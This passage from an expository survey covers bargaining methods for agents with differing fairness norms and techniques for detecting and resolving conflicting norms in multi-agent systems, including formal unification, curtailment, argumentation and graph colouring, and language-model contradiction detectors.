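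Outsiders can make safe improvements possible in even more cases. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, the players sell outsiders a financial contract whose value depends on the tokens, and safe improvements then exist in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements much more common and much larger.

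*Surrogate goals* apply a similar idea to threats. Suppose an extortionist might threaten to delete a company's files. The company builds its AI agent to respond to a threat against a worthless dummy file as it would to a threat against the real files. If the extortionist threatens the dummy instead and carries out the threat, the company loses nothing it cares about. The extortionist is no worse off, because the agent is just as likely to give in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that the company doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position, but the extortionist must believe that the agent will respond this way. The extortionist might also ignore the dummy and threaten the real files.

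People who design games for others can use safe improvements too. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. It is hard to say whether playing Chicken is better for them than getting $5 each, because that depends on how they would play Chicken. But sometimes we can show that one game would turn out better for them than another without knowing how they would play either.

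### Renegotiating after a clash

The token games require the parties to commit together. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let each party submit a program that can read the other's code. Each program has a default way of playing and a list of improvements it would accept, and works as follows:

1. Calculate what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
2. Look up the improvement, if any, that it would accept on that outcome.
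3. If the other program would accept the same improvement, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on the slot its own person prefers, they don't schedule a meeting. Assistants that can renegotiate would then agree to use the third slot.

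But the parties may want different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each can at least safely agree to the *Pareto meet minimum*, the point that gives each party the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. For the towns, that is 2 for Ashby and 1 for Thorpe, the same as the limit for unexploitable agents. This point doesn't depend on either town's norm, so they can calculate it without agreeing on what is fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* applies this result to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, they can avoid it.

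The result assumes that each party can read the other's code, knows its payoffs and expects no punishment for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that parties with unlucky beliefs can end up with no more than the guaranteed minimum, even with repeated renegotiation.

A known safety net could also make councils more stubborn. If it raises the payoffs for two rigid councils from 0, 0 to 2, 1 in the table that opens this section, a council facing a rigid opponent gets the same whether or not it gives way, and it still gains by being rigid if its opponent is flexible. Both may then be rigid and get 2 and 1, less than the averages of 3 and 1.5 they would get if both were flexible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid this by keeping the incentives of the original game.

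### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Must the parties know each other's payoffs? | Must they agree on what happens without a deal? | What must they commit to? | What can they still disagree about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unfair offers at random | Yes, at least the proposer's gains | Yes | Sometimes refusing a profitable offer | What is fair, at a cost to both |
| Sets of fair outcomes | Yes | Only if their ideas of fairness depend on it | Staying within their own sets | Which shared outcome to choose |
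| Meta-bargaining | Yes | Yes | Obeying the mechanism | Which mechanism to use |
| Token games | Yes | No | Acting on the tokens | Which token game to use |
| Renegotiation | Yes | No | Running the submitted program | Any improvement beyond the minimum |

All these methods are vulnerable to lies about payoffs. Under the Nash rule, a risk-averse agent sharing a pie with a risk-neutral one got only 33%, but could have got 50% by pretending to be risk-neutral. Inspecting an agent's code might expose this lie, but a company that is averse to risk could build an agent that really is indifferent to it. The other side would then have to find out what the company wants, which the agent's code may not show.

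People can also lie about their alternatives. Suppose the proposer, who wants more than half of the $20, falsely claims to have another offer worth $6. If the responder believes this and they split the remaining $14 equally, the proposer gets $6 plus $7, or $13, which is $3 more than half of the $20. Token games avoid this particular problem because the players compare each outcome with the corresponding outcome of the original game, regardless of what they expect to happen in that game.

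Commitment is hardest to sustain after things have gone badly. Refusing a $5 offer costs $5, which makes sense only if refusing affects what others offer. If nobody could have predicted the refusal or will hear about it, it deters no one. In the token game of Chicken, player 2 must concede before player 1 hands over 3 points, which player 1 would rather keep.

A clear advantage of random refusal is that each party can apply its own standard of fairness without asking the other to accept it or agreeing on a higher rule. However, the parties lose some deals when their standards differ. Meta-bargaining avoids some of these losses but requires agreement on a mechanism. Stastny and colleagues' definitions allow for disagreement at this level too, since agents can hold different higher-order norms, which are rules for switching between ordinary norms.

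Moving the dispute up a level may still reduce what is at stake. With Cliff available, the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky makes a difference of 0.6 units to Ashby, while the choice between van Damme's procedure and the one that raises the fallback makes a difference of 0.3. But the councils still get no water if neither gives way.

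## How can software detect that two norms conflict?

Bargaining methods help parties that hold different principles for choosing an outcome, but parties can also get stuck because their rules conflict. The rescue robots faced such a conflict when the hospital forbade moving a patient with a chest injury until a doctor approved, and the fire service required its crews to clear the building at once. If both organizations write their rules in a suitable form, a program can find such conflicts before anyone enters a building.

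### Writing a norm for a machine

A program has to know whom a rule binds, what it covers and when it applies. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007), in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, write an obligation as

⟨O τ₁:τ₂ φ ∧ γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ, td, ta, te⟩

and put P or F in place of O for a permission or a prohibition. Suppose the hospital announces at 6:00 that, from 9:00 to 17:00, no robot working as a rescuer may move a patient more than 5 metres. In this notation, the rule is

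⟨F A:rescuer move(X, D) ∧ D > 5, 6, 9, 17⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|
| O, P or F | Obligation, permission or prohibition | F |
| τ₁ | The agent that the norm binds | A (any agent) |
| τ₂ | The role in which it binds the agent | rescuer |
| φ | The action | move(X, D), moving patient X by D metres |
| γ₁ … γₙ | Constraints on the action's details | D > 5 |
| td | When someone declared the norm | 6 |
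| ta | When it takes effect | 9 |
| te | When it expires | 17 |

Terms that start with a capital letter are variables, so A stands for any agent and X for any patient. Lower-case terms name specific things. Each constraint compares two terms using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥, and all the constraints must hold at once, so a rule containing "or" has to be split into two norms. For example, permission to move a patient either less than 10 metres or exactly 15 metres would need one norm for each case.

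### Comparing two norms

Kollingbaum and colleagues say that two norms conflict if one prohibits what the other obliges or permits, and three conditions hold:

1. The terms match. The program looks for values of the variables that make the agents, roles and actions in the two norms identical. Logicians call this unification, and the set of values a substitution.
2. Under that substitution, the constraints of both norms can hold together.
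3. The periods overlap. If the second norm runs from ta′ to te′, this means that ta ≤ ta′ ≤ te or ta′ ≤ ta ≤ te′.

Their example has a permission and a prohibition:

- P A:R p(c, X) ∧ X > 50
- F a:b p(Y, Z) ∧ Z < 100

Suppose p(Y, Z) means paying Z pounds to Y. The permission lets any agent in any role pay c more than £50. The prohibition bars agent a, in role b, from paying anyone less than £100.

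The terms match if A is a, R is b, Y is c, and X and Z are the same amount. Both norms then concern agent a, in role b, paying c. The constraints become Z > 50 and Z < 100, which are both true for any amount between £50 and £100. If the norms also apply at overlapping times, they conflict over those amounts. A payment of £70 is both permitted and prohibited, while £30 is only prohibited and £120 only permitted.

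Changing any one of the conditions removes the conflict. If the prohibition covered only payments to d, the terms would not match, because c and d are different recipients. If it covered only amounts below £40, no payment could satisfy both constraints. If it took effect after the permission expired, the two would never apply at the same time.

Whether overlapping norms actually conflict also depends on what their variables mean. Santos and colleagues describe a rescue exercise in which one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor on a grid with 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45. Another forbids deploying it where 5 ≤ X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. The program reports a conflict because the two areas overlap where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. But if the agent only has to put the sensor at one position in the first area, it can obey both norms by choosing X = 20 and Y = 10. Of the 1,681 whole-number positions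 in the first area, 615 are outside the prohibited one.

Kollingbaum and colleagues assume that a norm applies to *every* value of its variables, and they leave norms that apply to "some value" for later work. That assumption makes sense for prohibitions, which usually rule out every case, but many obligations require only one case.

### Conflicts that depend on how the world works

Software can detect a direct conflict from the norms alone, as when one obliges an agent to publish its data and another forbids it. To detect an indirect conflict, it also needs information about how different actions are related. The robots' rules conflict indirectly because they name different actions, "clear the building" and "move the patient". A program can detect this conflict only if its data includes the fact that clearing a building involves moving everyone inside it.

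Kollingbaum and colleagues supply such knowledge through domain axioms of the form φ → φ′₁ ∧ … ∧ φ′ₙ, which means that doing φ amounts to doing all the actions on the right. A norm about φ then becomes a norm about each of those actions, and the program can compare these norms as before.

In their example, a research project's funding contract forbids anyone to publish the data. It also forbids the project leader to claim any expenses except staff costs and travel. The project needs an outside service to analyse its data and has two options:

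- A public service is free but obliges its users to publish their data. This conflicts directly with the ban on publishing.
- A private service keeps the data secret but obliges its users to pay a fee. Nothing in the contract mentions paying. With the axiom pay(X) → claim(X), however, the obligation to pay the fee becomes an obligation to claim it, which the contract forbids.

The second result is reliable only if the axiom is accurate. If the project leader could pay the fee from another grant, the program would report a conflict that did not exist. Without any axiom, it would miss a real conflict whenever the project had no other money.

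Obligations can also pass from one agent to another. In the same example, reporting an experiment involves doing it, and doing it involves sending data to a subcontractor, who must then analyse the data. The project leader's duty to report therefore creates duties for the subcontractor, which may conflict with the subcontractor's own rules.

Other programs use a wider range of relationships. Santos and colleagues describe Conflict Checker, which takes a description of a domain and works out who is affected by each norm. If a university permits something, the permission passes to its computing institute, then to the institute's professors, including John. An extended version also records which actions are preconditions of others and which cannot happen at the same time. It can therefore detect when two obligations conflict, such as obligations to be at opposite ends of a building at noon,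 even though neither norm prohibits anything.

### What counts as a conflict?

Under the usual test, two norms conflict if nobody could comply with both. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) explains this with obedience statements, which describe what happens when someone obeys a norm. For "killing is prohibited", the obedience statement is "killing is not done". Two norms conflict if their obedience statements cannot both be true.

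This test works poorly for permissions because nobody can obey or disobey them. In the payment example, agent a can comply with every norm by not paying the £70, so there is no conflict under this test.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to include permissions by replacing obedience with "conformity". An agent conforms to a permission by using it, and using the permission to pay £70 is incompatible with obeying the prohibition. Hill objects that the agent can also choose not to use the permission, in which case there is no incompatibility. Hart's standard also seems to imply that permission to open a window conflicts with permission to shut it, although Hart denied that two permissions can conflict.

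Hill instead defines a conflict as one norm interfering with the purpose of another. For example, a government might offer tax credits to encourage households to save fuel while deregulating natural gas to make it cheaper. Households can comply with both, but cheaper gas encourages them to use more of it. This definition captures conflicts that the usual test misses, but it is harder to automate. Kollingbaum and colleagues' notation cannot express a norm's purpose, so a program that compares norms in that form could not detect the conflict between the fuel policies.

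Hill divides conflicts into three kinds:

- In a *contradiction*, an agent has duties that it cannot jointly fulfil. One authority ordered an English sheriff to hand over the proceeds of a sale, and another ordered him not to. Duties can also contradict each other only in certain circumstances. Suppose a bus driver must drive safely and keep to the timetable. If a safe journey takes more than 75 minutes in today's traffic and the timetable allows 70, the driver must fail in one duty.
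- A *collision* involves at least one permission or legal power. US labour law required companies to bargain in good faith with unions, while bankruptcy law appeared to let an insolvent company cancel its union contract. Collisions are always avoidable, because nobody has to use a permission or a power.
- In a *competition*, the laws of two jurisdictions are candidates for deciding the same case. Suppose a married couple has a car accident in another state, and one of them sues the other at home. Their home state allows such lawsuits, but the state where the accident happened does not.

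Competition most closely resembles the situation of agents that answer to different organisations. It can also turn a conflict between two systems into a conflict within one of them. In the couple's case, their home state had a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, so its court had to choose between that rule and the state's policy of letting spouses sue.

Software researchers have paid more attention to the other two kinds of conflict. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) applies Hill's scheme to software agents but leaves out competition because it models only one normative system. In one example, a norm requires every agent to bid for a task once someone announces it, but another norm permits agents not to bid. The two norms conflict only if an agent uses the permission.

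These papers don't all use "conflict" and "inconsistency" in the same way, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Santos and colleagues found that the designers of NoA, a system for agents that reason about norms, reverse the usual meanings. In NoA, an "inconsistency" is an action that is both obligatory and forbidden, and a "conflict" is one that is both permitted and forbidden.

### Checking in advance or as events unfold

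Designers can look for conflicts before a system starts, when they still have time to rewrite the norms. But many norms come into force only because of what agents do later. *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an online marketplace where paying for goods creates an obligation to deliver them. Jules owes Rod £400 for 350 kg of copper, and Rod is forbidden to deliver anything to Jules. The conflict arises only when Jules pays, because Rod is then obliged to deliver the copper.

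Gaertner and colleagues compare three questions that a designer might ask:

1. Do any of the norms now in force conflict?
2. Will a conflict arise as the consequences of the current norms play out, if the agents do nothing more?
3. Could the agents ever bring about a conflict through their actions?

A program can answer the first two questions in a reasonable time. The third is intractable, meaning that no known method can solve large cases in a reasonable time. The proof translates the marketplace into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each token stands for a norm or a message. A conflict occurs if an obligation and a matching prohibition are ever in the same place, so guaranteeing that the marketplace is safe means ruling out every arrangement of tokens in which this happens. Computer scientists already knew that checking whether a Petri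 net can reach a given arrangement is intractable in general.

Gaertner and colleagues therefore check each norm when it arrives. Their program compares a new obligation with the prohibitions already in force, which takes time proportional to the number of norms. In the marketplace, it would detect the conflict as soon as Rod had to deliver the copper, but Jules would already have paid by then.

Although the general problem is intractable, some systems can still be checked. Gaertner and colleagues suggest looking for easier cases, such as nets without cycles. Many of the methods in Santos and colleagues' survey check for conflicts in advance, often by limiting what designers can write or by accepting that some checks will be very slow.

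| Method | When it runs | How it finds conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Contract analysis | In advance | Builds a model of every sequence of actions that satisfies a contract and looks for points where any further action breaks a rule |
| Model checking | In advance | Translates a design into a language that a standard verification program can search |
| Ontology reasoning | In advance | Describes a situation in which both norms apply and checks whether the description is consistent |
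| Unification and constraints | While running | Matches terms, constraints and periods |
| Plan inspection | While running | Checks whether a plan, or any of its side effects, would break a norm |
| Conflict graph | While running | Draws a line between every two norms that conflict |

All the detection methods in the survey look only for conflicts between two norms. Suppose a robot has an hour to carry out three duties that take 25 minutes each. It has time for any two, so a program that compares pairs finds no conflict, but all three would take 75 minutes. Checking larger groups soon takes much more computation. A set of 1,755 norms contains about 1.5 million pairs and 900 million groups of three.

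### When the norms belong to different agents

Kollingbaum and colleagues keep every norm in one global set. They suggest that each agent could keep its own set instead, but then a person or program would have to see both agents' sets to detect a conflict between them.

Several systems assume that the software has access to all the norms it compares. Santos and colleagues describe methods that merge the regulations of several bodies, or simulate several institutions together and look for facts that are true in one and false in another. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz gives one component access to the norms of all the stakeholders, though people often have to write these norms out by hand. The organisations behind two agents may be less willing to share their norms. A company's rules might reveal the highest price it will pay, for example, so it might show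 them only to a third party that both sides trust.

Software needs more than access to both sets of norms if the two sides use different terms. To compare the fire service's rule about "clearing" with the hospital's rule about "moving", a program needs an axiom that connects the two terms, and whoever writes it has to know what each organization means by its term.

Even with shared terms, these tests can miss the most important disagreement. Suppose one robot must "treat the sickest first" and another must "save the greatest number." The norms bind different robots, so their terms do not match and the program reports no conflict, but the robots reach an impasse when both obey. To detect the problem, the program would need data showing that each rescue takes both robots and that there is time for only one.

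The councils' principles are even harder to compare this way because neither "choose the largest total" nor "choose the largest minimum" names an action. A program has nothing to match until someone works out which well each principle selects.

### Finding conflicts in ordinary documents

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language. Language models can compare the clauses directly or translate them into formal rules for another program to check.

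Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, take the direct approach. Their system works in four steps:

1. Split the documents into clauses, and have a language model add a sentence of context to each. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could otherwise refer to holidays, overtime or purchases.
2. For each clause, find 25 others that are close in meaning either to it or to an invented clause that would contradict it.
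3. Have a small, cheap model remove the pairs that show no plausible contradiction.
4. Have a second model judge each remaining pair after reading the five clauses on either side of both.

For 100 policy documents from a local government, the second step reduced about 1.5 million possible pairs to 31,000, and the third left 490. The table shows the best model's results for each set of documents. F1 combines the share of contradictions the system found with the share of its reports that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

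| Documents | Contradictions | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government staff policies | 100 | 76 | 5 | 0.84 |
| University staff regulations | 50 | 43 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Confidentiality agreements | 409 | 374 | 29 | 0.92 |

Including the surrounding clauses made a large difference, because a rule's exceptions often come just before or after it. Without those clauses, the same model raised 29 false alarms instead of 5 on the local government policies. Giving a model search tools to look for more evidence made the results worse. Sami and colleagues think the extra material gave it irrelevant reasons to explain a contradiction away.

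These scores probably overstate how well the system would do on real contradictions. Sami and colleagues wrote the contradictions in the first two sets themselves and inserted them into the documents. If the system paired an inserted clause with the wrong original clause, they usually did not count this as a false alarm. For the confidentiality agreements, they compared clauses with a fixed list of legal statements instead of with each other.

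The system was also worse at finding contradictions between documents, which matter most when the rules come from different parties. In the local government policies, the models found 82–94% of contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents. For most of the contradictions that the best model wrongly rejected, it treated the two clauses as applying to different situations. Formal methods check this by matching terms and constraints, but here the model has to infer it from the text.

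Sami and colleagues define two clauses as contradictory when no course of action satisfies both. Like the older test, this definition has trouble with permissions. Their list of contradiction types includes one clause permitting what another prohibits, but an employee could comply with both by not using the permission.

The system did find five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in US Defense Department personnel policies. One concerned which form to use for reporting discrimination. Sami and colleagues confirmed all five by hand, but nobody knows how many others the system missed.

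Translating documents into formal rules makes comparing them more reliable, but the translation introduces errors. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract rules from documents such as the EU's AI Act and US health privacy regulations. Each rule records who it applies to, what it requires, and any conditions and exceptions. A logic program can then flag pairs of rules where one requires what the other forbids in overlapping circumstances.

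The models were fairly good at finding the passages that contained rules, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.84. They were much worse at filling in the details. The similarity between their entries and people's averaged 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the difference may be harmless, since people also disagreed about how to fill in several of the fields. But Datla and colleagues found that the models sometimes dropped qualifications or blurred the difference between "may" and "shall". Leaving out an exception can make software detect a conflict that doesn't exist, and reading "shall" as "may" can make it miss a real one. Datla and colleagues do not report how accurately the whole process detects conflicts.

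Newer systems restrict what the language model does. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a fixed template, and an ordinary program turns the result into a policy. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar system for controlling which software tools an AI agent may use. The system's automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the rules that a language model had extracted from an airline's policy, and 13% of those from a retailer's. In some of the tests, if two rules set contradictory requirements for the same tool, the system avoided choosing between them by applying neither to that tool.

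## When two norms conflict, which one gives way?

An agent that applies neither of two contradictory rules, as NOMOS sometimes did, has no guidance in the cases that both rules cover. The alternative is to narrow or drop one of the rules, but then someone has to decide which.

### Narrowing a norm

Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate curtailment with toy blocks. The action shift(X, Y, Z) moves block X from the top of block Y to the top of block Z. X can be a or b, Y can be r or s, and Z can be u or v, so there are eight possible moves. Two norms apply:

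- F shift(X, Y, Z) ∧ X = a, a ban on moving block a from anywhere
- P shift(X, Y, Z) ∧ X = a ∧ Y = r, a permission to move block a from r

The ban covers four moves, and the permission covers two of those four. To remove the overlap by narrowing the ban, a program takes these steps:

1. List the constraints of the norm that will stay as it is. For the permission, these are X = a and Y = r.
2. Negate one of them. Y = r becomes Y ≠ r.
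3. Add the result to the other norm.

The ban becomes F shift(X, Y, Z) ∧ X = a ∧ Y ≠ r. It now covers only the two moves of block a from s, and the permission covers its two moves from r.

The same clash can have several curtailments. A move falls outside the permission if any one of its constraints fails, so negating each constraint in turn produces a different narrowed ban. Negating X = a produces a ban on moving a block that both is and isn't a. No block fits that description, so the program can discard that ban.

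Other conflicts leave several useful versions. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, consider a ban on deploying a sensor wherever X = 100 and Y > 50. A second norm permits agent ag1, in role r1, to deploy the same sensor where X = 100 and Y > 100. The permission has five constraints (the agent, the role, the sensor, X and Y), which produce five narrowed bans. Two of these can never apply. The other three keep the original ban for:

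- every agent except ag1
- every role except r1
- positions where Y is no more than 100

Any one of the three narrowed bans would remove the conflict. But if the program kept only the last, every agent could deploy the sensor above 100, although the permission applies to just one. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore replace the original ban with all three, which exempt only ag1, acting in role r1, when it deploys the sensor above 100.

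If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms that have c constraints each, narrowing it can produce up to cⁿ versions. Ten norms with three constraints each could produce 59,049, though Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. When a norm is withdrawn, any norm that was narrowed because of it should get its old scope back. To do this, their program keeps a history of all the norms, returns to the point before the withdrawn norm was added, and adds the later ones again.

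This procedure doesn't determine which norm to narrow. Narrowing the permission to move block a, instead of the ban, would eliminate the permission entirely. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of an agent that should work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. Narrowing the work norm splits the working day in two, but narrowing the lunch norm removes the break altogether. When one norm lies entirely inside another, only narrowing the broader one preserves something of both.

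An earlier version of the method always narrowed prohibitions, to keep the agents' options open. That is risky when a prohibition protects someone. In the earlier research project, Kollingbaum and colleagues' program narrows the funder's ban on publishing data until nothing is left, so the free service's terms of use cancel the funder's condition.

### Authority, date and specificity

Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer write *policies* that determine which norm to narrow. Each policy describes two norms and a condition under which the first gives way to the second. The best-known conditions come from three legal principles.

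| Principle | Which norm prevails? | When does norm 1 give way to norm 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority (*lex superior*) | The one from the more powerful issuer | The role behind norm 2 outranks the role behind norm 1 |
| Later date (*lex posterior*) | The more recent one | Td < Td′, where Td and Td′ are the times when someone declared norms 1 and 2 |
| Greater specificity (*lex specialis*) | The one that covers a narrower set of cases | Norm 2's cases all lie within norm 1's |

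Vasconcelos and colleagues formalise the first two. For authority, each norm records the role of whoever holds the agent responsible for complying, and the designer ranks the roles, for example commander, lieutenant, sergeant and soldier. They describe specificity but give no formula, so the test in the last row is just the most natural one.

Joyce quotes the philosopher John Horty's example of specificity, a pair of table manners: don't eat with your fingers, but do if you are served asparagus. Specificity gives no answer when two norms only partly overlap. In the earlier rescue exercise, the area where an agent had to deploy a sensor and the area where it was forbidden to do so each included places outside the other, so neither norm was more specific.

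If no policy fits, Vasconcelos and colleagues' program narrows the norm it is currently adding. A designer who forgets to write a policy therefore favours older norms by default, which is the opposite of the later-date principle.

The three principles can also conflict. Suppose a hospital's board rules in January that robots must not move a patient with a chest injury until a doctor approves. In March, the head of the emergency department permits robots to carry such patients out of a flooding building. The ban has the higher authority, but the permission is later and more specific. Ranking the two norms by authority removes the permission, while ranking them by date or specificity keeps it and gives the ban an exception for floods.

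Designers usually deal with this by ranking the principles. Santos and colleagues describe a method by García-Camino and colleagues that applies date, specificity and the norm's stated importance in a fixed order. The hospital's robots leave the patient where he is if it ranks authority first, but they may carry him out if it ranks either of the other principles first. In NoA, the agent system mentioned earlier, the principle depends on how the norms overlap. If one norm's cases all fall within the other's, the more specific norm prevails, and if the norms only partly overlap, the more recent one does. These schemes always need a rule from outside the conflicting norms to decide which principle comes first.

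### Dropping norms from a graph

Priority rules compare two norms at a time, but an agent may face connected conflicts in which keeping one norm affects several others. In *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict*, Oren, Luck and colleagues (2008) treat this as a graph problem, using the example of Alice, who has five norms.

| Norm | Who imposed it? | Conflicts with |
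|---|---|---|
| a: must go to the theatre | Bob | b, c |
| b: must visit the hospital | Her sick mother | a, d |
| c: must cook dinner | Her friends | a, d |
| d: must write a paper | Her boss | b, c, e |
| e: may delay the paper | A superior | d |

Each norm is a node, and each conflict starts as a pair of arrows, one in each direction. Alice then removes arrows that run from a less important norm to a more important one. She ranks her boss above Bob, her mother and her friends, and Bob above her friends, but she doesn't rank Bob against her mother. She also prefers permissions to obligations. This leaves the following attacks:

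- a and b attack each other.
- a attacks c.
- d attacks b and c.
- e attacks d.

The result is an argumentation framework with two preferred extensions, {a, e} and {b, c, e}. Oren and colleagues choose the one with more norms, so Alice visits her mother, cooks dinner and delays the paper. If the two extensions were the same size, she would pick one at random.

Alice's mother's norm prevails because a hospital visit leaves time to cook, which makes that extension larger, not because Alice decided that her mother matters more than Bob. Changing one of Alice's other preferences would reverse the decision on all five norms. If she preferred obligations to permissions, d would attack e instead, and nothing would attack d. The only preferred extension would then be {a, d}, so Alice would go to the theatre and write the paper.

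Oren and colleagues tested the method on random graphs of 16 norms. It kept more norms than a simpler method that repeatedly picks an arrow at random and drops the norm it points to. But the test measured only how many norms an agent keeps, and one promise to a sick mother may matter more than several minor duties. The method also drops norms permanently, whereas curtailment would keep a norm for occasions when it causes no conflict.

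Odd-length loops cause a further problem. If a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a, no set of these norms except the empty one can defend itself. The only preferred extension is therefore empty, and the agent drops all three norms, although it could safely have kept any one of them. Oren and colleagues left this problem for later work.

### Colouring the graph

Joyce's method starts from the same kind of graph but makes every conflict run both ways. Its basic version has four steps:

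1. Draw a dot for each norm and a line between every two norms that conflict.
2. Colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. (Using the fewest possible colours can take a very long time, so Joyce suggests a fast approximate method.)
3. Give each colour a score.
4. Keep the norms that have the highest-scoring colour and drop the rest.

The designer can choose any scoring formula. One option is to count the norms of each colour. Another is to rank the norms by authority, date, specificity or anything else, and count the conflicts in which a norm of each colour outranks its rival. Two of the printed formulas seem to be reversed, so anyone implementing the formulas should check their direction. The one for date counts wins for the earlier norm, and the one for specificity favours the norm with fewer conditions.

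Alice's graph needs only two colours, one for {a, d} and the other for {b, c, e}. If she scores them by size, she keeps {b, c, e}, as before. Suppose she instead scores them by rank, with e first, then d, then a and b equal, then c. The colour of {a, d} gets 3 points, because the theatre outranks cooking, and the paper outranks both cooking and the hospital. The colour of {b, c, e} gets only 1, because the permission to delay outranks the paper. Alice therefore writes the paper, although she ranks the permission to delay it higher, because adding up points allows several minor wins to outweigh a more important loss.

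Joyce proves that the method always produces an admissible set. Norms of the same colour never conflict, and since every conflict runs both ways, each norm can defend itself by attacking whatever attacks it. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the norms of the lowest-scoring colour would also be admissible. It guarantees that an agent can follow the norms it keeps without conflict, but does not show that these are the right norms to keep. In Oren and colleagues' version of Alice's graph, e attacks d and nothing attacks e, so the set {a, d} is not admissible.

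A second version of the method goes through the remaining norms and adds any that don't conflict with those already kept. Joyce proves that this gives a complete extension, an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. In a graph where all conflicts run both ways, the result is also a preferred extension in the usual sense, because no larger admissible set contains it. Joyce uses "preferred" only for the set with the most norms, which the method can miss. In one example with six norms, the method keeps two, although three of the six are compatible.

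In tests on random graphs, Joyce found that adding these extra norms did not improve the total score by rank. Joyce also compared the number of kept norms with Oren and colleagues' results and reported that preferred extensions kept more than the largest conflict-free sets. This can't be right, because every preferred extension is itself conflict-free. The two labels were probably swapped.

The most ambitious versions use the other colours too. They go through the colours from best to worst and narrow each norm so that it gives way to those already accepted. An agent then follows its lower-ranked norms only when the higher-ranked ones don't apply. Every norm stays on the list, although some may no longer cover anything. Joyce's proof of coherence doesn't extend to the narrowed norms, and Joyce did not test these versions.

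### Working out what someone now wants

People often change their minds or add exceptions, so some norms that seem to conflict come from instructions one person gave at different times. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) provides rules for working out which norms the person now holds. The calculus is defeasible, meaning a later statement can cancel a conclusion drawn from an earlier one.

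It relies on two patterns of inheritance:

- *Obligations pass to more general acts.* If you must help cook, you must help and you must cook.
- *Prohibitions pass to more specific acts.* If you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables.

Suppose your sister first says, "You cannot cook vegetables on Monday", and later says, "You must help cook vegetables in the morning." The calculus works out her norms for Monday morning as follows:

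1. Her first statement forbids cooking vegetables.
2. Her second statement obliges you to help cook vegetables.
3. Nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the second statement also implies that helping is not forbidden.
4. The obligation to help applies on Monday morning, since nothing later contradicts it.
5. Cooking peppers is a kind of cooking vegetables, so the ban still covers cooking peppers on your own.
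6. Helping to cook vegetables is also a kind of cooking vegetables, so the ban would normally cover it too. Step 3 blocks this conclusion.

The second statement therefore creates an exception to the first. If your sister had made the two statements in the opposite order, the ban would have cancelled the obligation completely. In both cases the later statement prevails, but Olson and colleagues derive this from inheritance and defeat instead of adding a priority rule. They also leave the original statements unchanged, which avoids curtailment's long chain of edits.

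Olson and colleagues call greater specificity a red herring. Suppose your sister says, "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." The ban applies whichever she says first because the two norms don't conflict. Obligations don't extend to more specific acts, so she never required you to cook vegetables, and you can satisfy both norms by cooking something else. The same reasoning applies to the sensor exercise if a single position is enough, in which case curtailment would narrow one of its norms unnecessarily.

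This explains many cases, but it doesn't make specificity redundant. Suppose a host says on Monday that guests should eat asparagus with their fingers, and on Tuesday that nobody should eat with their fingers. Under the calculus, the second statement cancels the first, even for asparagus. Many guests would assume that the exception still applied, and lawyers often presume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in force. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that Horty, who was more concerned with law, treated norms as an unordered set. Their own assumption that later norms override earlier ones suits someone revising their own instructions better than it suits a body of law.

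The calculus is also only as plausible as its rules of inheritance. Philosophers have long objected to the first rule because it implies that if you must post a letter, you must post it or burn it. The calculus does not reproduce the principle of higher authority either, because it covers only one person's or institution's norms at a time. Olson and colleagues leave merging several parties' norms to future work.

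### When neither party outranks the other

Suppose a joint command puts the rescue robots under both services' rules, so they must clear the building at once but may not move the man with the chest injury until a doctor approves. Curtailment could resolve the conflict by making either the hospital's ban no longer apply in buildings that are flooding, or the fire service's duty no longer apply to people with chest injuries.

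The priority rules don't settle which solution to choose:

- *Authority* gives no answer, because neither service outranks the other. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest letting authority depend on the kind of action. The hospital could have the final word on patients and the fire service on evacuations, but carrying this man out is both.
- *Specificity* gives no answer either. The ban covers chest injuries in any building, and the duty covers everyone in this one.
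- *Date* does give an answer, but either service could win by reissuing its rule.

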